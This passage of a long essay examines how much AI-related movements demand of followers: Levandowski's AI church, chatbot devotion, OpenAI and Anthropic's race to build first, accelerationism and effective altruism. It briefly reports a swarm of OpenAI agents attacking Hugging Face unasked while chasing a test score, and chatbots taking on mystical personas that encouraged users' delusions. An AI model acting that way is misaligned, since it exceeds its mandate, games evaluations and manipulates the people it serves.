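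Siviq, a website that republishes the tax data of American nonprofits, has the church's return for 2015. It lists no activities, no money and three unpaid officers. It lists Levandowski, the "dean", as working five hours a week and the other two as working three hours each. One of those two was Lior Ron, a co-founder of Otto, who told *Forbes* that he hadn't known he had a role in the church. The church's accountant signed the return about four weeks later, on 30 October 2017. The listed hours are therefore poor evidence that the officers did any work.

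In February 2017 Google sued Uber, accusing Levandowski of taking 14,000 confidential files with him. On 16 May Uber threatened to fire him unless he cooperated with the case. The next day he drafted bylaws for the church, under which he would lead it until he resigned or died. Uber fired him two weeks later. That autumn he explained his religion to *Wired*, asking what else people could call something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human" but a god. Reporters wondered whether his faith was sincere or another scheme. He had registered the church more than a year before the lawsuit, so he didn't invent it to distract from the case, but he may have revived it for that reason.

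### What it asked for

A forum thread, *Way of the future or artificial intelligence as a religion*, preserves the text of the church's website. The church rejected the supernatural and held that superintelligence was inevitable. It said people should stop trying to hold it back and prepare to share control of the planet with machines. It also said the machines might treat humanity like "a beloved elder" if the handover went well.

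The church believed that everyone could help "(and should)", but nobody needed to write code or give money. The only kind of help it specified was spreading the word. It added that the change might take a very long time, "so please go back to work and create amazing things".

The church thought machines might need to know who was friendly to them, and it planned to keep track of "who has done what (and for how long)". Levandowski also hinted that people's cooperation might determine whether machines treated them as pets or as livestock. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told The Revealer that this worried him, as did Levandowski's role as the god's messenger.

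The passage resembles Roko's basilisk, except that the church did not demand all of someone's disposable income or set any other amount. An anxious believer could therefore never be sure she had done enough. However, nobody has reported seeing the record or worrying about it.

### Looking for the members

In November 2017, *All Hail The Godbot* (Brean, 2017) reported that the church had no worshippers, scripture or rituals. It apparently never acquired any. In 2021, Futurism's *True Believer* described it as a church that had never held a gathering.

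Its finances give the same impression. The church had $175,172 in the bank in 2017 and the same amount in 2019. Its revenue in 2019 was one dollar, so it probably took no collection from a congregation that year.

Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received an 18-month sentence in 2020, but Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it. The next month, Levandowski announced that he had closed the church and given its money to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which fights racial discrimination in court. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) dates the formal dissolution to the end of 2020. The Revealer puts it a year later, but the tax data show no assets left in 2020, which supports the earlier date. They also show only $33,674 in expenses that year, far less than the reported gift, though the gap may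 mean nothing because Siviq hadn't finished processing that return.

In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was reopening the church. He said that "a couple thousand people" were already trying to build a "spiritual connection" with AI, Business Insider reported. He now also described the church as a way for people in rural America to understand AI and influence how companies build it.

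In 2024, The Revealer looked for the couple of thousand people and found a Reddit group with 342 members, including its own reporter. The group's apparent leader declined an interview because "it tells me not to speak to the press", and said that "it" was not his press team. He may have been joking. There is no evidence that Levandowski had approved the group.

University of Groningen's *Is AI a religion* describes the relaunched church as having struggled to get started. No one has documented any members of the first church. The only membership figures for the second are a count of a few hundred people who clicked a button to join a group that may have been unofficial, and a much larger number for which the founder is the only source.

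### Older groups with a technological god

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, who had founded a satellite radio company and a biotechnology company, started Terasem in 2004 with her wife, Bina. It teaches that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. Its followers believe that people are gradually making God by building ever more capable and benevolent technology.

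Terasem encourages its followers to store their memories, photographs and opinions in a "mindfile", from which future software might reconstruct them. The Rothblatts also commissioned a talking robot modelled on Bina, which suggests that they were sincere. But keeping a mindfile asks little of followers, and they can keep whatever religion they already have. Someone who never makes one loses her own chance of being reconstructed but doesn't put anyone else in danger.

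The Turing Church, which the Italian physicist Giulio Prisco set up around 2010, is even more loosely organized. It is mainly an online discussion of questions such as whether advanced technology could one day resurrect the dead.

Mormon transhumanists have gone further in joining technology to an existing faith. Lincoln Cannon, their leading theologian, told Epstein that he considers the resurrection of the dead and the singularity "the same thing". Mormonism asks its members for a tenth of their income and asks young men to spend two years as missionaries. These heavy demands apply to Mormons whether or not they expect the singularity, and are much older than the idea of superintelligence.

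### Devotion to a chatbot

People who worship a future superintelligence can't talk to it yet, while people devoted to a chatbot can talk to it at any hour. Beth Singler told Ritter, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that no earlier technology had taken the form of a designed personality in this way. The two kinds of devotion can mix. In October 2024, for example, the Reddit group's weekly prayer was a passage from the Infinite Backrooms, an online archive of chatbots' conversations with one another.

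Way of the Future left filings, bylaws and tax returns, but no accounts from worshippers of what they did. Reports about chatbots mostly concern people who belong to no organisation, and often come from worried relatives.

In May 2025 *Rolling Stone* published several such accounts. One woman said her partner came to believe that ChatGPT was teaching him to talk to God, then that the chatbot was God, and then that he was God himself. He told her he might have to leave her if she didn't start using it too, because he was growing so quickly that they would no longer be compatible. Readers have only her account, but if it is accurate, he was prepared to give up more for a chatbot than Levandowski ever asked of anyone. He might have become fixated on something else if ChatGPT had not existed.

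That September, Adele Lopez looked for signs of something more collective in a post on LessWrong. She collected posts by people whose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, had taken on mystical personas that often referred to spirals. Some posted manifestos, along with prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Reporters later called the phenomenon "Spiralism".

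This is better evidence of a following, because anyone could read the posts. They also show something like a duty to spread the persona. But chatbots had written much of the text, so the posts can't show how many users believed it or what they gave up for it.

Other reports are much weaker. Ritter refers to "religious communities that worship chatbots" but doesn't name one. *Cult of Anthropic Insiders Rumored to Be Worshipping Claude as a God* (Tangermann, September 2026) repeated a rumour that some engineers at Anthropic worship the company's chatbot. Tangermann got it from a columnist at *The Spectator*, who added "if true". Neither writer identified an engineer or described an act of worship, so the report is evidence only that the story is popular in Silicon Valley.

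Many more people use chatbots to practise an ordinary religion. In June 2023 hundreds of people attended a service at a Lutheran church in Germany where ChatGPT delivered the sermon through an avatar on a screen. That autumn Jay Cooper, a pastor in Texas, had ChatGPT write a Sunday service and found that it "lacked soul". The developer of Bible Chat, an app for Christians, claims more than 40 million users. Nearly all of these people still pray to the same God as before, so counting them as devotees of chatbots would make that devotion look like a mass movement.

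### Why the demands were so slight

Way of the Future had a god but told people to go back to work. Some members of Leverage Research, which didn't call anything a god, gave it their working lives, their homes and most of their friendships. Religious language can't explain this difference in commitment, because religions often ask for a great deal, as the longest-lived communes that Kanter studied did.

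Levandowski may not have believed in his own church. Keane thought that only Levandowski could say, and that a founder can start out sincere and become manipulative, or the reverse. Insincerity would explain why he did so little, but not why he asked for so little, since a fraudulent prophet usually wants money. Some people suspected a tax dodge. Even if every dollar in the account was his own, deducting it would have saved him less than $100,000, and he then gave the money away. Publicity is a likelier motive. The Rothblatts of Terasem seem entirely sincere, yet they also demand little.

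The lack of a deadline probably mattered more. If the handover "won't happen next week", a believer has time to finish her degree and see her family. But Leverage set no date for the end of the world either, and some of its members still worked very long hours.

At Leverage, colleagues were also housemates, who could see whether someone was working and tell her why she wasn't. Nobody in Levandowski's church could do this, because nobody met. Even if its website had made a strong demand, people would have read it alone and could have closed the page. But the man in *Rolling Stone*'s account seems to have put his relationship at risk without any group. He talked constantly with a chatbot that encouraged him, which may have influenced him in some of the ways housemates influenced people at Leverage.

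Close company can't fully explain the demand for total commitment either, because many people live with friends and ask little of one another. The group also needs an important task that won't get done unless its members do it. Way of the Future taught that superintelligence was coming whatever anyone did. Believers might make its arrival more peaceful, but the church gave them no way to tell whether they had. Someone who believes this has little reason to make sacrifices, however high the stakes.

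Calling AI a god may have weakened the demand for total commitment, because a god that is certain to arrive doesn't need much help. Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought of superintelligence as a machine that somebody would build, probably badly, so there was always more work to do.

Levandowski's last decision about the money fits this reading. He still expected AI to transform the world, but he gave the church's $175,172 to a civil rights charity to support criminal justice reform after the George Floyd protests, because he wanted it to do some good immediately. Salamon had estimated that donations to the Singularity Institute would save eight lives per dollar, which would mean about 1.4 million lives for the same amount. Anyone who accepted her estimate would have found it very hard to give the money to the civil rights charity instead.

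## OpenAI, Anthropic and the accelerationists

Levandowski told believers in superintelligence to go back to work, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic pay thousands of people, many of them very well, to build it. Leaders of both companies have also written that the result could be a catastrophe. An employee who works until midnight may be trying to save the world or to protect the value of her shares, and she may not know how much each reason matters.

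### What the companies say they are for

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that it had to put humanity's interests first. It feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and help it.

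In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described two more safeguards. OpenAI capped investors' returns so that nobody would "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous" for the sake of unlimited profit. The nonprofit could override investors and cancel what the company owed them.

Not much of this is left. A restructuring in 2025 ended the limit on returns. Fortune (2026) reported that the restructuring gave the nonprofit 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest, though the nonprofit still appoints the board. Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the last change removed every mention of safety. The charter contained a promise, but in *Our principles* (2026) OpenAI says only that it expects "periods where we need to collaborate"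 with governments and other AGI projects before going further.

Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He guessed that it could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, cure most cancer and mental illness, and double the human lifespan to 150. He didn't expect a singularity within days, because cells don't grow any faster when someone smarter is studying them.

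In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei considered what the same country of AIs might destroy. He thought it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He didn't accept that AI will inevitably seek power, and worried more about odder routes to disaster. An AI might decide that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or that it is playing a video game and has to beat everyone else. He still called humanity's odds good.

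Amodei has also argued against the state of mind that leads to total commitment. In the first essay he criticized company leaders for talking about the world after AGI as if they were "a prophet leading their people to salvation". In the second he warned against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and against the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that "quasi-religious" was a way to lower the status of people more worried than Amodei. Quartz wrote that Amodei's second essay also read as "a positioning statement" for his company.

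### The argument for building it first

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, explained why someone who fears AI might build it in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which came out years later in a lawsuit. He thought it almost certain that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whatever we do.
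2. Whoever builds it first will have a great deal of influence over how it turns out.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
4. So we should try to be first.

Anyone can make the third claim. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind, already feared that AI would cause human extinction, but OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google with the technology. Anthropic's founders came to distrust OpenAI. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. At most one of these companies can be the most careful, and each new one is another rival for the rest to worry about.

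A company can be right that it is more careful than its rival and still make things worse by competing. Suppose a reckless company working alone would build an AI with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a careful one could reduce that to 10 per cent. If the careful company joins in and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15 per cent. But the two companies are now racing, and if hurrying adds five percentage points to the risk from each, the total is back at 20 per cent. If it adds more, the careful company has increased the danger, even though it is still the safer of the two.

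Critics object that the argument can justify almost anything. If a company has to stay ahead to do good, it has a reason to accept money it would rather refuse, or to shorten a test. In July 2025 *Wired* published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He disliked the idea of enriching dictators, but considered it much harder to stay at the frontier without their money. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, describes this reasoning as moral debt, in which a company justifies risks now by the good it will do later, and keeps postponing its safety promises. Jacob Coxon called joining the race a "hubristic gamble" in his resignation post, quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). He thought rushing to solve alignment "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories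 available".

The first premise may also be false, and people inside a race are badly placed to notice. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined because they feared Germany would get it first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

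In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means that a company can show that careful practices are possible and make its rivals copy them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks her to say so to the companies she turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

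There is some evidence for this. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that when Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But Amodei admits that the method works better for the company in front and that being in front speeds up the whole field. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what would convince the company of this, and by then it might have many thousands of employees and investors who would not want to reach that conclusion.

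### Slowing down

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. That September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

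Amodei gave two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

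He proposed embedded evaluators at every leading company, then limits on speed agreed among companies in democracies, then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not propose to halt training. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and he thinks the 2023 calls for one made little sense because studying AI's dangers on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

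Amodei changed his position within a year and named the events that changed it, which people who have built a career on a position rarely do. This is some evidence against the objection a sceptic might raise, that companies will keep finding it too early to slow down until slowing down can no longer help.

His essay links its central phrase to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies. People who sign a letter give up much less than people who resign, so signing is weaker evidence of how strongly they feel. But it may be more useful, because a company can replace one worried researcher with a less worried one but can't easily replace a large part of its staff.

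### The letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff had shown this three years earlier, for the opposite purpose. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, with a mostly new board.

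According to the letter, the board had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The signers quoted this as proof that the directors were unfit. But the charter put the duty to humanity first, and a company with that duty has to accept that humanity might, in some circumstances, be better off without it. The signers were also proposing to move to Microsoft, which had no such charter.

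They had ordinary reasons to sign. Investors were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and without Altman the sale might have collapsed. *Business Insider* later reported that long-serving staff, who had the most money at stake, called colleagues late on Sunday night and urged them to sign. It also reported that hardly anybody wanted to work for Microsoft. Many employees also liked Altman and were angry with a board that wouldn't explain itself.

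Lawyers who reviewed the episode for the new board concluded that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because it was worried about the safety of OpenAI's products. Employees who thought OpenAI was humanity's best hope and employees who wanted the money would both have signed the letter, and we can't tell from it how many there were of each. It would therefore be wrong to describe the letter as a vote for money over safety.

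### Effigies and long hours

Sutskever also signed the letter, although he had voted to remove Altman. He was then OpenAI's chief scientist and the closest thing it had to a spiritual leader. *The Atlantic* reported that month that he had led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party. At a retreat for the company's leaders, he burned a wooden effigy he had commissioned from a local artist to represent an AI that didn't share human goals. Karen Hao, one of the article's reporters, later wrote that he had talked to colleagues about building a bunker before OpenAI released AGI, and had assured them that entering it would be optional.

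OpenAI's staff chanted, which Levandowski's church never did. But the stories about the chanting and the effigy are a few anecdotes from several years, and people chant at ordinary office parties too. Nobody has reported that OpenAI required anyone to join in. The effigy suggests that Sutskever took the danger seriously enough to want his colleagues to feel it, but it gave him no lasting authority over them. When he turned against Altman, nearly all of them sided with Altman.

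The companies asked employees for long hours much more than for ceremony. In June 2025 *Wired* reported that many OpenAI employees worked 80 hours a week and that the company planned to close for most of a week so they could recover. Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI that summer, wrote that he had worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and worked most weekends, to launch a programming tool in seven weeks. He had a newborn at the time. He called it the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade and was clearly proud of the result.

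Young bankers and lawyers work similar hours, so a belief about superintelligence isn't needed to explain French-Owen's. He could also see whether he had succeeded, because the tool either launched or it didn't, and he had somewhere else to go afterwards. The belief may have more effect on how long people keep up these hours. A banker's deal eventually closes, but someone who thinks the next two years will decide humanity's future has a reason to work every week as hard as a banker does in the last week of a deal.

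### Equity and silence

Employees at technology companies usually receive part of their pay as shares that vest, or become theirs, after a set period. Unvested shares discourage employees from leaving, much as handing over property discouraged members of Kanter's communes from leaving. OpenAI's agreements also put at risk shares that had already vested.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although he said his equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists him among the researchers who left because they lost trust in the company's leaders.

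Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained the provision. Within a week of her first report, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity and that it was releasing them from the promise, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

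Altman's statement that OpenAI had never used the power is a weak defence, because the threat worked best if nobody had to carry it out. The same is true of the threat from Roko's basilisk, but OpenAI's employees could read this one in a contract. It also silenced the people best able to tell the public whether the company was keeping its promises. OpenAI may have wanted only to protect its reputation, as an ordinary firm might, but it also claims that its first duty is to humanity.

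The grievance hasn't disappeared. In October 2026 *New York Magazine* interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to 不懂经's summary of the interviews, companies may make people choose between their vested shares and the freedom to criticise. The eight left in different years, though, so this may refer to OpenAI's old agreements. Another complaint was that leaders listened earnestly and promised to change, but didn't.

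### Leaving on grounds of conscience

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He trained new models, which he said felt at first much like any other mathematical research. By the time he left, he was frightened of the models Anthropic was about to train, or if not those, the ones after them.

He resigned after four months. Staff had to stay for six before their first shares vested, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owned equity in OpenAI and had a well-paid career behind him, but leaving without shares makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners.

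Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that several people had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, holds much the same view of the danger as Coxon, who left. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes the companies as trapped by the argument for building first. Hubinger thought that argument was a good enough reason to work at Anthropic, but Coxon no longer did.

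While working at Anthropic, Hubinger said publicly that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His being able to say so is also evidence that Anthropic lets employees speak openly about its shortcomings. Leverage Research, by contrast, reprimanded someone for starting an unrelated blog.

Coxon's resignation probably didn't slow Anthropic's research, because the company can replace him. Any good it did came from the attention it drew. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest in the risk, which grew when the chief executives called for a slowdown. Amodei published his essay days after the resignation, but he doesn't give it as a reason and may have been working on the essay for weeks.

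Reporters tend to list these departures together, which makes them look more alike than they are. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left over safety in 2024, saying that it had "taken a backseat to shiny products". NDTV gives a similar reason for Sutskever's departure, but his farewell message said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) covers several departures from February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" but didn't specify why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users. Two co-founders of xAI quit the same week, and the article gives no reason for either. Of *New York Magazine*'s eight, some feared losing control of AI,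 while others objected to military work or thought they could study unemployment better from outside.

These people gave up money and influence, and some gave up careers they had wanted since they were students. None seems to have lost a home or family by leaving, and several soon had new work on the same problem. Former staff have set up an organisation, AVERI, to audit AI companies from outside.

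### Giving the money away

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company had promised to match their donations. He thinks wealthy people are obliged to give money away, because AI may make a few of them far richer than anyone in history while other people lose their jobs.

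Eighty per cent is a lot to give away, although a founder with $10 billion would still keep $2 billion. The pledges make greed a poor explanation of why the founders want Anthropic to succeed, but they don't remove the pressure to succeed. An extra $1 billion in donated shares would save about 270,000 children by GiveWell's estimate for malaria nets, if charities could spend that much as effectively. An employee who has pledged her shares can therefore tell herself that children will die if a product is delayed, and she would find it harder to accept a delay than someone who only wanted the money for herself.

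### Delay as murder

Accelerationists apply this thought to AI itself. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented if people hadn't stopped its development are "a form of murder". Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, feels some of the same urgency.

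The argument uses the same arithmetic that leads other people to give up everything for AI safety, but here the danger lies in waiting. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. If AI could prevent only a third of deaths, a quarter of a point would be enough. If future generations also count, as they do in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, the required reduction falls almost to zero.

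So by this calculation, haste makes sense only to someone who thinks the risk is tiny or that delay won't reduce it. If a year of work on alignment would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9, waiting saves 80 million lives in expectation and loses at most 60 million. If careful companies paused for the year while careless ones caught up, the delay might save nobody.

Andreessen thinks the risk is tiny. In June 2023 he argued that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals and so won't decide to kill anyone. The attack on Hugging Face made that harder to believe. He could reply, correctly, that OpenAI's agents were only trying to do well on a test that people had set, but they still attacked the company.

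He is wrong to call delay "murder" even if his numbers are right. Drug regulators make companies test new medicines, and some patients die waiting for them. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. If it had been harmless, her caution would have kept a safe drug from patients, but she still wouldn't have murdered anyone, because she was trying to find out whether it would hurt people. By his reasoning, hurrying AI would also be murder, on a larger scale, if it killed everyone.

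Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave a friendlier reply in November 2023. He agreed with Andreessen that slowing technology usually does harm. But he thought AI was different because it might displace humans as the most capable species on Earth. He proposed speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software.

Some accelerationists would reject this calculation. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started on Twitter in 2022 as a reply to effective altruism. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos. An early statement of its principles expressed no particular loyalty to biological life, as long as intelligence kept growing. Someone who believes that might consider a future of machines without people a success, so the 8 billion deaths wouldn't decide the question for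 them.

The movement has asked very little of its followers. Many added "e/acc" to their names on Twitter, which they could easily remove, and some started companies. Accelerationists believe that the stakes are enormous and that every day counts. Elsewhere, such beliefs have been enough to make people give up their savings and sleep. But investors already pay people to build AI quickly, so accelerationists who see that work as the best way to help humanity seldom have to choose between the cause and their own interests. Even Andreessen, who has called slowing AI a form of murder, opposes regulation the way American investors usually do. His firm has put tens of millions of dollars into a political campaign fund.

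## Effective altruism and FTX

Effective altruism, unlike accelerationism, began by asking people to give away a tenth of their income. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009, and for five years its members pledged this money to fighting poverty in the developing world. In 2014 the organisation reworded the pledge so that members could give to whatever they thought would do the most good.

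By then some effective altruists thought AI safety was the problem most worth working on. Effective altruists usually compare problems by asking how large they are, how much good extra work would do, and how few people are already working on them. Bostrom's argument about the future made extinction look larger than any other problem, and hardly anyone was working on the danger from AI. One more person adds 1 per cent to the effort in a field of 100 people, but only a ten-thousandth of 1 per cent in a field of a million. It was, and still is, much harder to say whether extra work on AI safety would help.

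The career adviser 80,000 Hours, named for the hours in a working life, has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. Others in the movement came to this view more slowly. Poverty was easily the top cause in the movement's 2015 survey. By 2024 AI had drawn level, and 35 per cent of respondents called it a top priority, against 30 per cent for global health and poverty. The most involved members rated AI higher than the rest did, perhaps because people become convinced as they learn more, or because the unconvinced lose interest and leave.

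### A tenth of one's income

By August 2026, 11,153 people had taken the pledge, according to Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*. They promise to give at least a tenth of their income, until they retire, to the charities they consider most effective. Giving What We Can estimates that $200 a month could save a life every two years. At that rate, someone who earns $47,000 after tax, which puts her among the richest 2 per cent of people in the world, would save about one life a year by giving a tenth. She can spend the other $42,300 as she likes without breaking the pledge.

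People can also take a Further Pledge, under which they decide how much they need to live on and give away everything above that. Twenty-two people have taken it, about one for every 500 who have taken the ordinary pledge. Neither pledge is legally binding, and people can withdraw. The organisation usually publishes members' names, so withdrawing may be embarrassing.

Most effective altruists give much less than a tenth of their income. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that the median respondent gave 2.96 per cent in 2019, and that the median gift was $528. About one in five gave a tenth or more. Fewer than half of those who said they had taken the pledge reported giving a tenth that year, though some had only just taken it. Respondents who said which causes they had supported reported giving about $1.7 million to global poverty and $418,000 to AI and other long-term causes.

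These figures are old, and only 1,423 people answered the question about donations. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that even among the most involved members, only about 40 per cent complete the survey, and it suspects that generous people were more willing to report their giving. If so, the true median was lower. Busy people with high incomes may also have skipped the survey, in which case it missed some large gifts. Still, the answers suggest that the movement's typical member does not give up everything. Anthropic's founders, who pledged 80 per cent of their wealth, are very unusual donors.

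### A career, and a date

Unlike the pledge, 80,000 Hours asks people to reconsider their careers. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced in March 2025 that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, and that it would focus on helping people make the change go well. It said it would do little or no research into careers in other fields. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it admitted that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. It also wrote that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI, and that people could accidentally do a lot of harm in some places, such as AI companies.

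The forum user untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to promise that it would return to its old approach if, for example, AI models had failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation had said only that it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong and would need a fairly strong reason to change course. In early 2026 it replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade". It said it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gave neither period more than an even chance.

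The organisation deserves credit for publishing the correction. But someone who left university in 2025 because of the earlier date may have had time to finish her degree.

### Degrees, pensions and children

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later left. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told *Forbes*, as quoted in Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She took a writing job at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Nate Soares of MIRI told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he didn't put money into his retirement account because "I just don't expect the world to be around."

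Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, said in July 2026 that some people in her field were wondering whether to delay having children or not have them at all, because the next few years might be the most important of their careers. People can go back to university and catch up on savings at some cost, but they may not be able to have children later.

These choices follow from very high estimates of the danger, not the ones most researchers give. Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent over ten years comes to about 4 per cent over a four-year degree, if the risk is the same every year. It would also reduce the expected value of a pension by only about a tenth, which is little reason to stop saving. Blair thought extinction likely in most scenarios, so her decision made more sense by her own estimate. She also left to work on the problem, which is a better reason than fear because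 she could do something useful with the time.

No survey seems to have counted how many people have made choices like these. Reporters look for students who leave university because of AI rather than worried students who stay. When a student asked on the movement's forum whether to drop out, one person replied that they would strongly discourage almost anyone from doing so.

People also made such sacrifices for causes other than AI. Julia Wise, who has worked for years on the wellbeing of people in the movement, once thought it would be wrong for her to have children because the money they cost could save other people's children, but she changed her mind and had them. Her concern was poverty, and nobody had given her a deadline. Larissa MacFarquhar's 2015 book *Strangers Drowning* tells the story.

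### Guilt and exhaustion

Spencer Greenberg, whose team had surveyed people working on AI, animal welfare and similar causes, was Rodriguez's guest in July 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. 80,000 Hours reports that 68 per cent had trouble switching off from work, 59 per cent had experienced burnout, and 56 per cent felt guilt. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or depression, but 45 per cent had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the strain.

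The survey was small, and people who were struggling had more reason to respond. The numbers are also less unusual than they look. When *Nature* surveyed 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51 per cent had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. The two surveys' questions differed, but ambitious young people with insecure jobs may feel much the same whether or not they think humanity is in danger.

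Wise, Low and Darnell (2025), in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, report a more positive result from a larger survey in 2022. Most of the effective altruists who responded said the movement had been neutral or good for their mental health. Wise and her colleagues acknowledge that people who had bad experiences had often left before the survey, and that nobody has compared members with similar people outside the movement.

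Leaving can be hard even when nobody tries to stop you. One person wrote anonymously that they had given up working with children for a career that was supposed to do more good. They were unhappy for years but carried on, partly because so many effective altruists they knew were suffering and still working. When they tried to go back, they could no longer do the old job as well and had lost the family support they had counted on.

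Leading figures in the movement advise people to stop before this happens. Greenberg told Rodriguez that working as hard as possible is a bad way to get the most done, just as an athlete who never rests gets injured. This is good advice for most people, though it is less convincing when the deadline is short. Wise and colleagues go further, writing that members' wellbeing has value in itself and that anyone may step back or leave.

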